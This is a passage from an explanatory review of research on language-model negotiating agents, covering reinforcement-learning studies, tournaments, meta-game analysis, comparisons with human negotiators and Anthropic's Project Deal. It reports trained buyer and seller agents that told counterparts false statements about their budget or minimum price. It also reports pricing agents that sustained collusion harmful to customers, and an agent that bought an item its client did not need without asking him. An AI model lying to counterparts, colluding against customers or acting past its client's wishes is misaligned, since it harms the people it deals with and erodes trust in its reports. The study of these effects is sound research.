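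The smaller model's mistakes fit this account. In the negotiations with o3-mini where no deal was possible, the original 8B seller accepted a loss 4% of the time. Imitation cut this to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5%. The 14B seller hardly ever made this mistake at any stage, so a better model may depend less on the reward to avoid it.

Any penalty for accepting a loss would break the tie. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, even a small penalty could have a strong effect when some attempts in a group end in a bad deal and others in a walk-away. A penalty for failed talks, like the −0.3 that Tabacof and Joglekar used, would make this particular problem worse, because the seller would lose 0.3 points for leaving and none for accepting $90.

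Bergemann and colleagues attribute the falling surplus shares to the same reward. They argue that the models learned to close deals too readily because a deal can earn something and leaving never does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models had been earning more by holding out. The 8B seller averaged 43% of the surplus over all talks after imitation and only 25% after reinforcement learning, so training lowered the main score it was supposed to raise. The points for commands and consistency may have offset this loss. For example, a model that accepts early has few chances to be inconsistent.

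The final models are also oddly similar to the original ones, given that reinforcement learning started from the imitation models and penalised departures from them. Across all eight combinations of model, role and opponent, the final agreement rate is within 3 percentage points of the original and the surplus share is within 5. Bergemann and colleagues report that the models spent the first 20 steps learning to write valid commands, which imitation should already have taught them. A technical fault might explain part of the result.

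### A buyer that learned to open low

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without imitation learning, to buy Amazon products from a fixed copy of the original model. Each side could speak up to six times. A program blocked any seller reply that went below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes.

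For a budget *b*, a seller's cost *s* and a price *p*, the buyer's reward for a deal was

*R* = (*b* − *p*) / |*b* − *s*|

The researchers kept the reward between −1 and 1. Ending without a deal earned 0, and a buyer that offered more than its budget or broke the required format immediately got −1. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, the buyer's best option was to leave.

The buyer's strategy changed several times over 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations:

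- **Rounds 0–12:** At first the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower and got better prices.
- **Rounds 12–20:** Its openings became so low that talks dragged on and often failed. The rare bargains roughly offset the failures, so its average reward stalled.
- **Rounds 20–30:** It opened a little higher and closed more deals.
- **Rounds 30–60:** It lowered its openings again, but this time the agreement rate stayed at about 90%.

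Liu and colleagues attribute the last change to persuasion. The buyer did talk for longer, but it may also have learned to time its price increases better. The study doesn't include a test that could separate these explanations, such as keeping the buyer's prices but replacing its messages with neutral ones.

The next table shows results from tests on 128 new products. In some tests, the seller was GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting, which the buyer had not faced before. The shares are averages over all talks, including those that ended without a deal. Every deal splits the whole surplus between the two sides, so the seller's share is the agreement rate minus the buyer's share.

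| Buyer | Seller | Agreement rate | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | Qwen | 73% | 18% | 56% |
| Trained Qwen | Qwen | 92% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 92% | 40% | 52% |
| Trained Qwen | GPT-5.4 | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 18% | 73% |

The trained buyer's share fell by almost half against GPT-5.4, the stronger seller, so some of its success came from adapting to the seller it trained with. But it still got more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer against the same seller, which suggests that much of what it learned carries over to other sellers. With the Qwen seller, the buyer exceeded its budget in 10.35% of tests before training and 0.10% after.

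Liu and colleagues also told the Qwen seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.70 against the begging seller, 0.50 against the insulting one and 0.12 against the stubborn one. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, got 0.28, 0.07 and −0.02. The trained buyer reached a deal with the stubborn seller in 40% of talks, while none of the untrained models reached 10%. These sellers were the practice partner with an extra paragraph of instructions, so this test is weaker evidence of transfer than the GPT-5.4 test.

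In one negotiation from the published transcripts, over a bottle of cologne, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The original model offered $50, then revealed its maximum and paid all of it. The trained model opened at $10, went up to $25, then offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The buyer's budget was in fact $26 higher, and the false statement helped it earn a reward of about 0.79, while the original model earned 0.

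The reward gave the buyer no reason to avoid false statements. Many people would consider this one an ordinary bluff about a budget, but the reward wouldn't distinguish it from a lie about, say, a rival offer. We can't tell from one transcript how often the trained buyer lied.

### One seller and several buyers

The same team then trained a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The seller negotiates privately with three buyers over one product. It can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it must choose which buyers to pursue. The buyers are frozen copies of the buyer trained in the earlier study, which makes them harder opponents than an agreeable, untrained model.

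One buyer's budget was 40% to 55% of the list price, another's was 65% to 80%, and the third's was 100% to 115%. The seller didn't know which buyer was which, and all three had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so their opening offers revealed almost nothing about their budgets. For a deal at price *p*, with cost *c* and list price *l*, the seller's reward was (*p* − *c*)/(*l* − *c*), capped at 1. The seller earned 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost or broke the format.

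The researchers used CISPO instead of GRPO, again with eight attempts per product. In the first 12 steps, the seller's rate of pricing below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%. From step 12 to step 30, its agreement rate rose from 46% to 62%, but it sold at close to cost and spoke to fewer buyers. It learned to get good prices only after step 30. By step 72, its deals captured about 68% of the gap between cost and list price, and about 97% of them were with the buyer with the largest budget.

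| Seller | Average reward | Agreement rate | Deals with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers, as in training | | | |
| Trained Qwen | 0.58 | 83% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 68% | 38% |
| Original Qwen | −0.15 | 36% | 57% |
| Five buyers, new conditions | | | |
| Trained Qwen | 0.54 | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.40 | 95% | 47% |
| Original Qwen | 0.06 | 74% | 56% |

GPT-5.1, also set to reason at length, contacted nearly all three buyers but usually sold to the wrong one. The trained seller quoted the list price to each buyer and watched who raised their offer. This works very well when exactly one buyer can afford the list price, as was always the case in training.

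The trained seller's lead shrank in the new conditions, where there were five buyers and nine messages, budgets ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price, and buyers chose their own opening offers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers, which now made the richest buyer easier to spot. The seller may also have kept its old habit. With these budgets, there is about a one-in-three chance that no buyer can afford the list price, and the seller failed to reach a deal in 29% of its talks.

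All the buyers in the new conditions also came from three points in the training run of one earlier agent, and one of those points was the practice partner itself, so none of them were truly unfamiliar. The seller's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against people or other companies' models.

The seller also bluffed about its minimum price. For a stroller bag that cost it $18.75, it told one buyer that its minimum was $34.99, the list price, and told another that it couldn't accept less than that. It then accepted $32.50 from the second buyer. Training didn't introduce this tactic, since the original model, selling the same product, gave its minimum as $20 and then accepted $19. The trained seller made a much bigger false claim and stuck to it for longer.

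### Similar rewards, different results

When a deal is possible, Bergemann and colleagues' utility reward and the buyer's reward in Liu and colleagues' first study both give the agent its share of the surplus for a deal and zero for a failure. Yet Liu and colleagues' buyer raised its share on deals from 24% to 84%, while Bergemann and colleagues' models ended up taking no more of the surplus than before training. The zero for leaving therefore can't by itself explain why Bergemann and colleagues' models lost what they had gained from imitation.

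The −1 penalties in Liu and colleagues' studies help explain the difference in loss-making deals. Their buyer and seller learned within about 12 steps to keep to their limits, while the 8B seller, which had no such penalty, got worse.

Several other differences could explain the surplus shares. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, up to 60% of the total reward came from commands and consistency, and a penalty for departing from the starting model limited how much the agent could change. Liu and colleagues used neither these rewards nor the penalty. Their models were also larger, and each learned only one role. Their buyer practised against a weaker opponent, which made low offers succeed sooner, but its results against GPT-5.4 show that it learned more than how to exploit the weaker opponent.

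The length of training may also matter. If Liu and colleagues had stopped training their seller at step 30, they would have reported that reinforcement learning trains a model to close deals at poor prices. Their buyer would have looked worst around round 20, when it was getting stuck in deadlocks. None of the three studies changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

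A developer can safely adopt the penalty for loss-making deals, because it has almost no downside and doesn't affect good deals. It also makes sense to test a new agent on many negotiations where no deal is possible, because otherwise an agent that always makes a deal would look excellent.

### What an agent's own surplus teaches it about cooperation

When a buyer and a seller haggle over one item, they can cooperate only by reaching a deal when one is possible. Rewarding an agent for its own surplus teaches this to some extent, because the agent earns nothing if the negotiation fails. Liu and colleagues' buyer went through a period of deadlock and came out of it without any reward for fairness. Training raised its agreement rate with the Qwen seller from 73% to 92%.

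The seller's share fell from 56% to 15%. Compared with a GPT-5.4 buyer, the trained buyer left the pair worse off because more talks failed. It gained about 23 percentage points of the surplus, while the seller lost about 39. A buyer rewarded only for its own score will accept extra failures if the remaining deals are good enough.

Self-interest contributed more to joint value when there were several buyers. The buyer who can pay the most is usually the most profitable one for the seller, and a sale to that buyer also creates the largest total gain. In the stroller-bag example, the three buyers' budgets were $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A sale to the first would have lost money, and a sale to the second would have created $7.08 of surplus. The seller sold to the third, which created $19.62 of surplus, with $13.75 going to the seller and $5.87 to the buyer.

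In deals with several issues, Tabacof and Joglekar's selfish sellers either raised joint value or mostly took points from the buyer, apparently depending on the learning rate. But the researchers ran each combination of model size and learning rate only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

All these rewards cover only a single negotiation. The seller of the stroller bag told the buyer twice that it couldn't take less than $34.99, then accepted $32.50. The buyer would have good reason to doubt the seller next time, but training had no repeat negotiations, so the seller had nothing to lose by bluffing.

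## Tournaments between negotiating agents

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained took 77% of the surplus when bargaining with one seller and 41% with another, so neither figure alone measures how well it bargains. A round-robin tournament reduces this problem by having every agent bargain with every other, usually in both roles, and averaging the results, so no agent can do well merely by drawing easy opponents. But the averages still depend on which agents entered, and a different set of entrants can reverse the ranking.

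Chawla and colleagues, for example, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls. The table shows what their fair and stubborn agents scored when they negotiated with one another. The figures are approximate because they come from slightly different pairings.

| Agent | Score against a fair agent | Score against a stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Stubborn | 8.7 | 1.1 |

Suppose five agents enter a tournament in which each plays every other agent and a copy of itself. If four are fair and one is stubborn, the stubborn agent wins, averaging 7.2 points to the others' 6.5. If four are stubborn and one is fair, the fair agent wins by 5.2 to 2.6, even though both types of agent behave the same way as before.

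Organisers can make a ranking less dependent on a habit that the agents share by entering very different kinds of agent. The November 2026 tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* pits language models against negotiators based on fixed rules, search, optimisation and learning.

### Five models with the same instructions

Besides training their own agents, Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between five models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against all five, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 200 of the listings, no price suited both sides.

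The seller always named the first price, and talks could last up to ten rounds. All the models received the same instructions, including advice to open ambitiously, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if necessary. The table covers the listings where a deal was possible, and the surplus shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Agreement rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Agreement rate as seller |
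|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 had the largest share and the highest agreement rate in both roles. Counting failed talks as zero doesn't change the order of the models in either role.

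As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its cost each round. For a bicycle with a cost of $60, o3 would ask for $182, then $115, $85 and $71. A seller that opened at $120 and gave up half the remaining gap each round would ask for $120, $90, $75 and $67.50. So o3 could offer the buyer much larger reductions and still ask for more at every stage.

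As a buyer, o3 raised its offers more slowly than any other model. Bergemann and colleagues describe its approach as price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer according to what that customer will pay. When selling, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself, which resisted more.

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus across the tournament. This may be partly because they spoke first, since an opening price can act as an anchor, as it does with people. But when DeepSeek played itself, the seller got only 51.5%, compared with 67.7% when o3 played itself. Speaking first seems to have helped little when the seller didn't open with an extreme price.

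### Conceding quickly and closing fewer deals

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest surplus share and the lowest agreement rate of any buyer. It also conceded fastest, closing 67% of the gap between its offer and its limit each round, compared with 47% for o3. If a buyer with a limit of $100 opens at $60, its next offer is about $87 at Flash's rate and $79 at o3's. At Flash's rate, the seller quickly learns that the buyer can pay more, so the seller has less reason to lower the price.

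It is less obvious why a buyer that concedes quickly should also close fewer deals. Perhaps it reaches its price limit early and then has to repeat its offer or leave, while the seller waits for another large increase. Flash's talks were also the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, so it may have given up too soon. We can't tell from the data whether either explanation is right, because Bergemann and colleagues calculated concession rates only for talks that ended in a valid deal, not for those that failed.

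This result also comes from only one model in one role, and as a seller, Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1. It is a good counterexample to the idea that an accommodating agent at least gets more agreements, but it is weak evidence that accommodation causes failures.

As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the least, took 72.6% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals, which fits the more familiar trade-off between winning a larger share and closing more deals. o3 avoided that trade-off against these opponents, but a tough agent may not always be able to.

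The stronger models were also more consistent. o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% whether its limit was low or high. Flash's share rose from 17% for the lowest fifth of limits, where there is usually less room for mistakes, to 30% for the highest fifth.

### Deals that should not have happened

In the 200 listings where no price suited both sides, sellers facing o3 accepted a price below their own limit 5% of the time on average. For every other buyer, the figure was 0.4% or less. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its limit in 23 of 200 negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 19. o3 hardly ever broke its own limit as a buyer and never did as a seller.

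Averaged over all five buyers, GPT-4.1 and Flash accepted losses in 2.3% and 1.9% of these negotiations. Those averages come to exactly 23 and 19 deals, so both sellers accepted losses only from o3 and would have accepted none in a tournament without it.

Such a deal can benefit the buyer while making the pair worse off. If a seller's floor is $100, a buyer's limit is $90 and they agree on $85, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15. These deals didn't help o3 in the ranking, because Bergemann and colleagues ranked the models only on listings where some price was acceptable to both sides. A tournament that added up each agent's own gains would have rewarded o3 for them.

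In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that stronger models also take more from weaker ones in other kinds of negotiation, though they make deals more efficient. More than 30 models played over 5,000 games about dividing items, negotiating treaties and setting public budgets. Gaps in ability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their bargaining, so o3's long reasoning may not explain its lead.

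### One model with hundreds of instructions

Bergemann and colleagues varied the model and kept the instructions the same. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and her co-authors at MIT ran an open competition that varied the instructions instead. Entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The organisers told the model to forget anything it had learned about negotiation and rely on the entrant's advice.

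In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Every agent met every other in both roles, and the two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations. The organisers judged the agents on their own gains, the joint value of their contracts, the impression they left on counterparts and how few messages they needed.

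To study the effects of style, the organisers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). Instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

The next table shows how much an agent's own result changed, on average, with 50 more points of warmth or dominance. Failed talks count as $0 in the table and chair negotiations and as 500 points in the contract negotiations.

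| Subject | Average result | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | No clear effect | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

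In the table negotiations, as in the contract negotiations, warm agents earned more overall but less per deal. Their advantage in all four negotiations came from reaching more deals. Dominance brought better terms for the chair and the employment contract, but it raised the average over all talks only for the chair.

Warmth had a similar effect on joint value. With 50 more points of warmth, joint value across all negotiations rose by about 340 points for the employment contract and 520 for the rental contract. Among completed contracts, warmth made no clear difference to joint value. A completed contract was worth roughly 4,300 or 5,500 points to the pair, depending on the contract, while a failed negotiation was worth only 1,000. Warm agents created value mostly by avoiding failed negotiations, with little sign that they found better trades.

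After each negotiation, the counterpart model answered a questionnaire about its outcome, the fairness of the process and the relationship. It rated warm agents higher across all talks. Among talks that ended in a deal, though, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by only about 0.02 points or less, compared with a typical rating of 5.7. The higher ratings, too, seem to depend mainly on whether the talks ended in a deal.

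These results don't prove that warmth causes better outcomes, because entrants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in how much agents earned, so other features of the instructions and the negotiations mattered much more. Warm agents did better in the first round, but when the organisers compared 157 entrants' agents across rounds, they found that entrants had on average made them less warm and more dominant for the final.

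Tournament entries with a competitive aim can have very different instructions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it gained little. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It reached deals, earned a lot and still left a good impression.

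The overall winner, NegoMate, assessed its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. Some entries exploited the models' tendency to follow instructions, which won good terms but could leave a very poor impression.

### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

A tournament winner is a good choice only as long as other people keep using the agents it beat. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues address this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by treating the choice of agent as a game of its own, called a meta-game, in which each player chooses a language model to negotiate on its behalf. They estimated the payoffs from each pairing of models in negotiations to divide items that each side values differently, then looked for equilibria in the choice of agent.

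The fair and stubborn agents above can serve as an example. Suppose many clients each choose one of these agents, and the agents meet at random. If everyone uses fair agents, a client who switches to a stubborn one gets 8.7 points instead of 7.0. If everyone uses stubborn agents, a client who switches to a fair one gets 4.7 instead of 1.1. Neither population is stable. If a fraction *q* of the agents are stubborn, then

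fair agent's average = 7.0 × (1 − *q*) + 4.7 × *q*

stubborn agent's average = 8.7 × (1 − *q*) + 1.1 × *q*

These are equal when *q* is about 0.32. Both kinds of agent therefore survive, with about one stubborn agent for every two fair ones. Everyone averages 6.3 points, less than the 7.0 they would get if they all used fair agents.

A small change in behaviour could produce a different equilibrium. If fair agents refused lopsided deals so often that stubborn agents averaged less than 7.0 against them, nobody in an all-fair population would gain by switching to a stubborn agent. But if stubborn agents learned to settle with each other for 5 points each, a stubborn agent would score higher than a fair one against either type. Everyone would then choose a stubborn agent and get 5 points, though all would prefer the all-fair population.

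Bergemann and colleagues' results allow part of the same analysis for price haggling. Suppose a buyer and a seller both start by using DeepSeek, then the buyer switches to o3, and then the seller does too.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| o3 | o3 | 32.3% | 67.7% |

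Each switch helps the side that makes it. After both switches, the buyer is worse off than at the start but probably can't gain by switching back, because the other four models averaged only about 21% as buyers against o3. A company that buys as often as it sells would average half the surplus whether everyone used DeepSeek or everyone used o3. When companies haggle over a single price, one company can gain a lot by adopting the winning model first, but companies as a group gain nothing from better bargaining unless it also produces more deals.

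An equilibrium covers only the agents the researchers entered, so a new agent can upset it. It can also be good for the players but bad for other people. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents that repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Two of the six strategies selected for the meta-game were stable when both firms used them, and collusion, which benefits the firms and harms their customers, could persist among rational agents. *CoopEval* (2026) also lets players choose which model will represent them, in games where self-interest works against the group.

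### Friendly messages and firm prices

The two tournaments' results can be reconciled. In one, Flash was the weakest buyer because it conceded fastest. In the other, the MIT competition, warm agents did better than cold ones, but their warmth was mainly in their manner. An agent can be friendly and still concede slowly, as Therapist 2.0's instructions suggest. Although o3's opening prices were extreme, its large reductions gave buyers a reason to keep talking.

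The tournaments also differed in how often talks failed. When a deal was possible, Bergemann and colleagues' models reached one about 94% of the time. With so few failures to avoid, an agent's rank depended mostly on the terms it negotiated. In the MIT final, about a third of the talks failed, so an agent could gain a lot by keeping its counterpart from leaving.

Part of that difference may come from the model. GPT-4o-mini also failed to reach a deal in nearly half of its talks on TERMS-Bench, where the leading models almost always succeeded. Warmth might therefore add less to an agent's earnings when both sides use the stronger models of late 2026. Many of the failures may instead have come from entrants' instructions to be ruthless, and a stronger model that follows those instructions faithfully could then fail just as often. Running the same instructions on several models would help separate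 these explanations.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, cautioned that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. That side may stay however badly the other behaves. A ruthless agent could therefore rank first in a tournament where its counterparts have poor alternatives, but lose most of its deals when they have better ones.

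## Negotiating with people and on their behalf

The tournament agents bargained with other programs on behalf of imaginary clients. Anyone who uses an agent for real business also needs to know how well it bargains with people and whether it understands what its client wants. The small networks that faced people in 2023 often accepted poor trades or pressed for ones that hurt both sides. Language models bargain much better than those networks, but whether they bargain better than people depends on the model and the game.

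### Language models against business-school students

Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiations at an elite American business school. Of these, 23 were the job-offer talks between students described earlier. In 89, a student tried to sell a property to a language model, negotiating only the price. In the other 55, a student and a model negotiated a different job offer with several terms, shortly after the students had lessons on that kind of negotiation. Talks lasted at most six rounds, and about 92% of those between students and models ended in a deal.

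According to the researchers, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students. They estimated skill from the gap between the two sides' surplus shares, using this model:

expected gap = *g*(skill of A − skill of B + effect of speaking first + effect of the roles)

Here *g* is an S-shaped curve. In the property exercise, the students always sold and the models always bought, so its results alone can't separate skill from the advantage of being the buyer. The job exercise is a better test because students played both roles. But they did it in their own time as a course assignment, so some may have hurried and others may have had help.

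The researchers also compared the student pairs with pairs of copies of the same model, using the same job offer. The student pairs averaged 87.4% of the available joint gain, and the table shows the share each model's pairs achieved. In the last column, each model ran inside an extra program that tracked what both sides seemed to want and planned goals for each round.

| Model | Model alone | With planning program |
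|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The planning program helped the weaker models most. Without it, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, and the bottom four models did significantly worse. With it, the top three models did significantly better than the students, and none did significantly worse.

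The table shows seven of the study's 13 models, which were selected from 326. To qualify, a model had to walk away when no deal was possible and reach a valid agreement in this same job negotiation. The results therefore describe models that can negotiate competently, and an average model would do worse. Bargaining with a copy may also be easier than bargaining with a different counterpart, since both copies approach the problem the same way.

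### Trading chips in groups of three

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, designed a new game so that language models couldn't rely on familiar examples. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone knows that a green chip is worth $0.50, but each player has private values, between $0.10 and $1, for the other colours. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three proposals. If both other players accept, the game picks one of them at random.

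Suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90. If the first player trades it to the second for a green chip that both value at $0.50, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40.

The researchers recruited 216 Americans online and paid them $4 plus their gains from one of two games. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game. They measured each group's total gain against the most it could have earned without leaving any player worse off than at the start.

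In the version with three colours, people earned 59% of that maximum and language models up to 62%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents earned 74% to 80%.

A Bayesian agent multiplies its gain from each possible trade by the chance that somebody will accept. Suppose the chips are only green and blue, and the agent values blue at $0.60. Offering ten green chips for ten blue ones would earn it $1. A player who values blue below $0.50 will accept, and there is a 69% chance that at least one of the two other players does, so the offer is worth $0.69 on average. Offering only seven green chips would earn the agent $2.50, with a 48% chance that somebody accepts, so that offer is worth about $1.20 on average. The agent makes the greedier offer even though both players will probably refuse it.

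Greed works well here because a refusal uses up one turn without ending the game, and the agent learns something about the others' values from it. Each agent also assumed that the others would accept any trade that benefited them, which was true because they were all programs of the same kind. That assumption would fail with people who turn down a profitable trade because it looks unfair, as it did for the selfish agents that Kraus reviewed.

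GPT-4o earned about as much as people did but traded differently. Playing with copies of itself, it proposed cautious trades that gave the other players a good deal and were usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fair but were refused more often. Qian and colleagues never put people and programs in the same group, so their results don't show which would earn more if they played together. A person who asked for more than GPT-4o did might well have received most of the benefit of its generous trades.

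### Why the comparisons disagree

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four language models, and its findings were less favorable to the models than those of Zhu and colleagues. People adjusted their offers to the situation, including which side had the stronger position, while the models stayed at extreme points in the zone of possible agreement and hardly adapted.

This finding is compatible with GPT-5's success, because a rigid bargainer can still get good terms. In price haggling, an extreme opening offer often leads to a better price, as it did for o3. Rigidity is a greater disadvantage in a negotiation with several issues, because the two sides have to find trades. The studies also measured different things. *LLM Rationalis?* looked at how offers changed, Qian and colleagues mainly at a group's total gain, and Zhu and colleagues at both the total and its division.

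The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o and Gemini from May 2024, more than a year older than GPT-5. In the job negotiation, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differed by more than 15 percentage points with identical instructions. But newer models don't always bargain better. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about seven months after GPT-4.1 and did no better on its own. Qian and colleagues also tried two models newer than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and neither could reliably propose valid trades.

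Adding a planning program can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 3 alone did slightly worse than the students, but with the planning program it matched GPT-5. The human participants also differed between studies. MBA students who have just finished a negotiation course are a harder standard than people recruited online, so GPT-5's results against them are more impressive than a tie with online participants would be. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

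### How people treat a machine

People may also bargain differently when they know their counterpart is a machine. In a 2003 experiment on the ultimatum game, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people refused offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often from a person than from a computer. This suggests that people might accept worse terms from an agent than from a human negotiator.

However, nobody stood to gain from the computer's offers in that experiment. When an agent negotiates for a landlord, the landlord profits from a low offer, and a tenant may resent it as much as one the landlord makes in person.

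People may also cooperate less when they know they are dealing with a program. In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a program. The programs were better than humans at getting people to cooperate when the people believed they were playing a human, but not when they were told the truth. Developers who test an agent without disclosing that it is a program may therefore overestimate how well it will do when the law or good manners require disclosure.

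Delegating to an agent can also change the client's behaviour. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found in 2018 that people made fairer decisions when they instructed an agent in advance than when they bargained directly. In later experiments by Johnathan Mell and colleagues, however, people who had just had a bad negotiating experience were more willing to let their agent deceive the other side.

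### A market of Claudes

In nearly all the games so far, researchers gave each agent a precise list of what it should value. A real client has to explain this, usually in a few vague sentences. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic asked 69 employees in its San Francisco office to let agents buy and sell their belongings, and each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic's Claude model interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and their preferred bargaining style.

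The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system for a week in December 2025. They could not consult their clients, an arrangement Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. When asked afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. In two, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Random assignment makes the comparison between models much more reliable than if people had chosen their own.

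The better model got better prices. In one version, an Opus agent selling a broken folding bike asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and the agent suggested splitting the difference, as people on eBay often do. The bike sold for $65. In another version, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The table gives some of Anthropic's estimates. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the significance levels it reports.

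| Comparison | Estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Price with Opus as seller | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 higher |
| Price with Opus as buyer | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 lower |
| Price with an aggressive buyer | $0.56 higher | $3.30 lower to $4.50 higher |
| Client's satisfaction with Opus (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.27 lower to 0.70 higher |

An item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, which is a quarter of the average price of $20.05. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain and the buyer's gain would almost cancel out.

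Opus clients also made about two more deals each than Haiku clients in the mixed markets. They may have taken some of those deals from the Haiku clients, because there was no clear increase in the total number of deals. The all-Opus market that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three, one of which also used only Opus, averaged about 199.

### Did people notice, and did toughness help?

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. People also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents.

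These results are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion but don't establish it. With only 28 people, a moderate preference for Opus could go undetected. Some deals could also have been unfair despite the fairness averages, because a deal rated 2 and another rated 6 average 4. And people may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

Surprisingly, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Sellers who wanted a tough agent got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for about $26 more to begin with. Their items weren't significantly more or less likely to sell.

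This is weak evidence that toughness makes no difference. Based on the ranges in the table, aggressive buyers might have saved as much as $3.30 an item, more than the estimated benefit of having Opus as a buyer. People also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

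### When an agent doesn't know its client

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste accurately, but he didn't need a second snowboard, and asking him first would have prevented the purchase.

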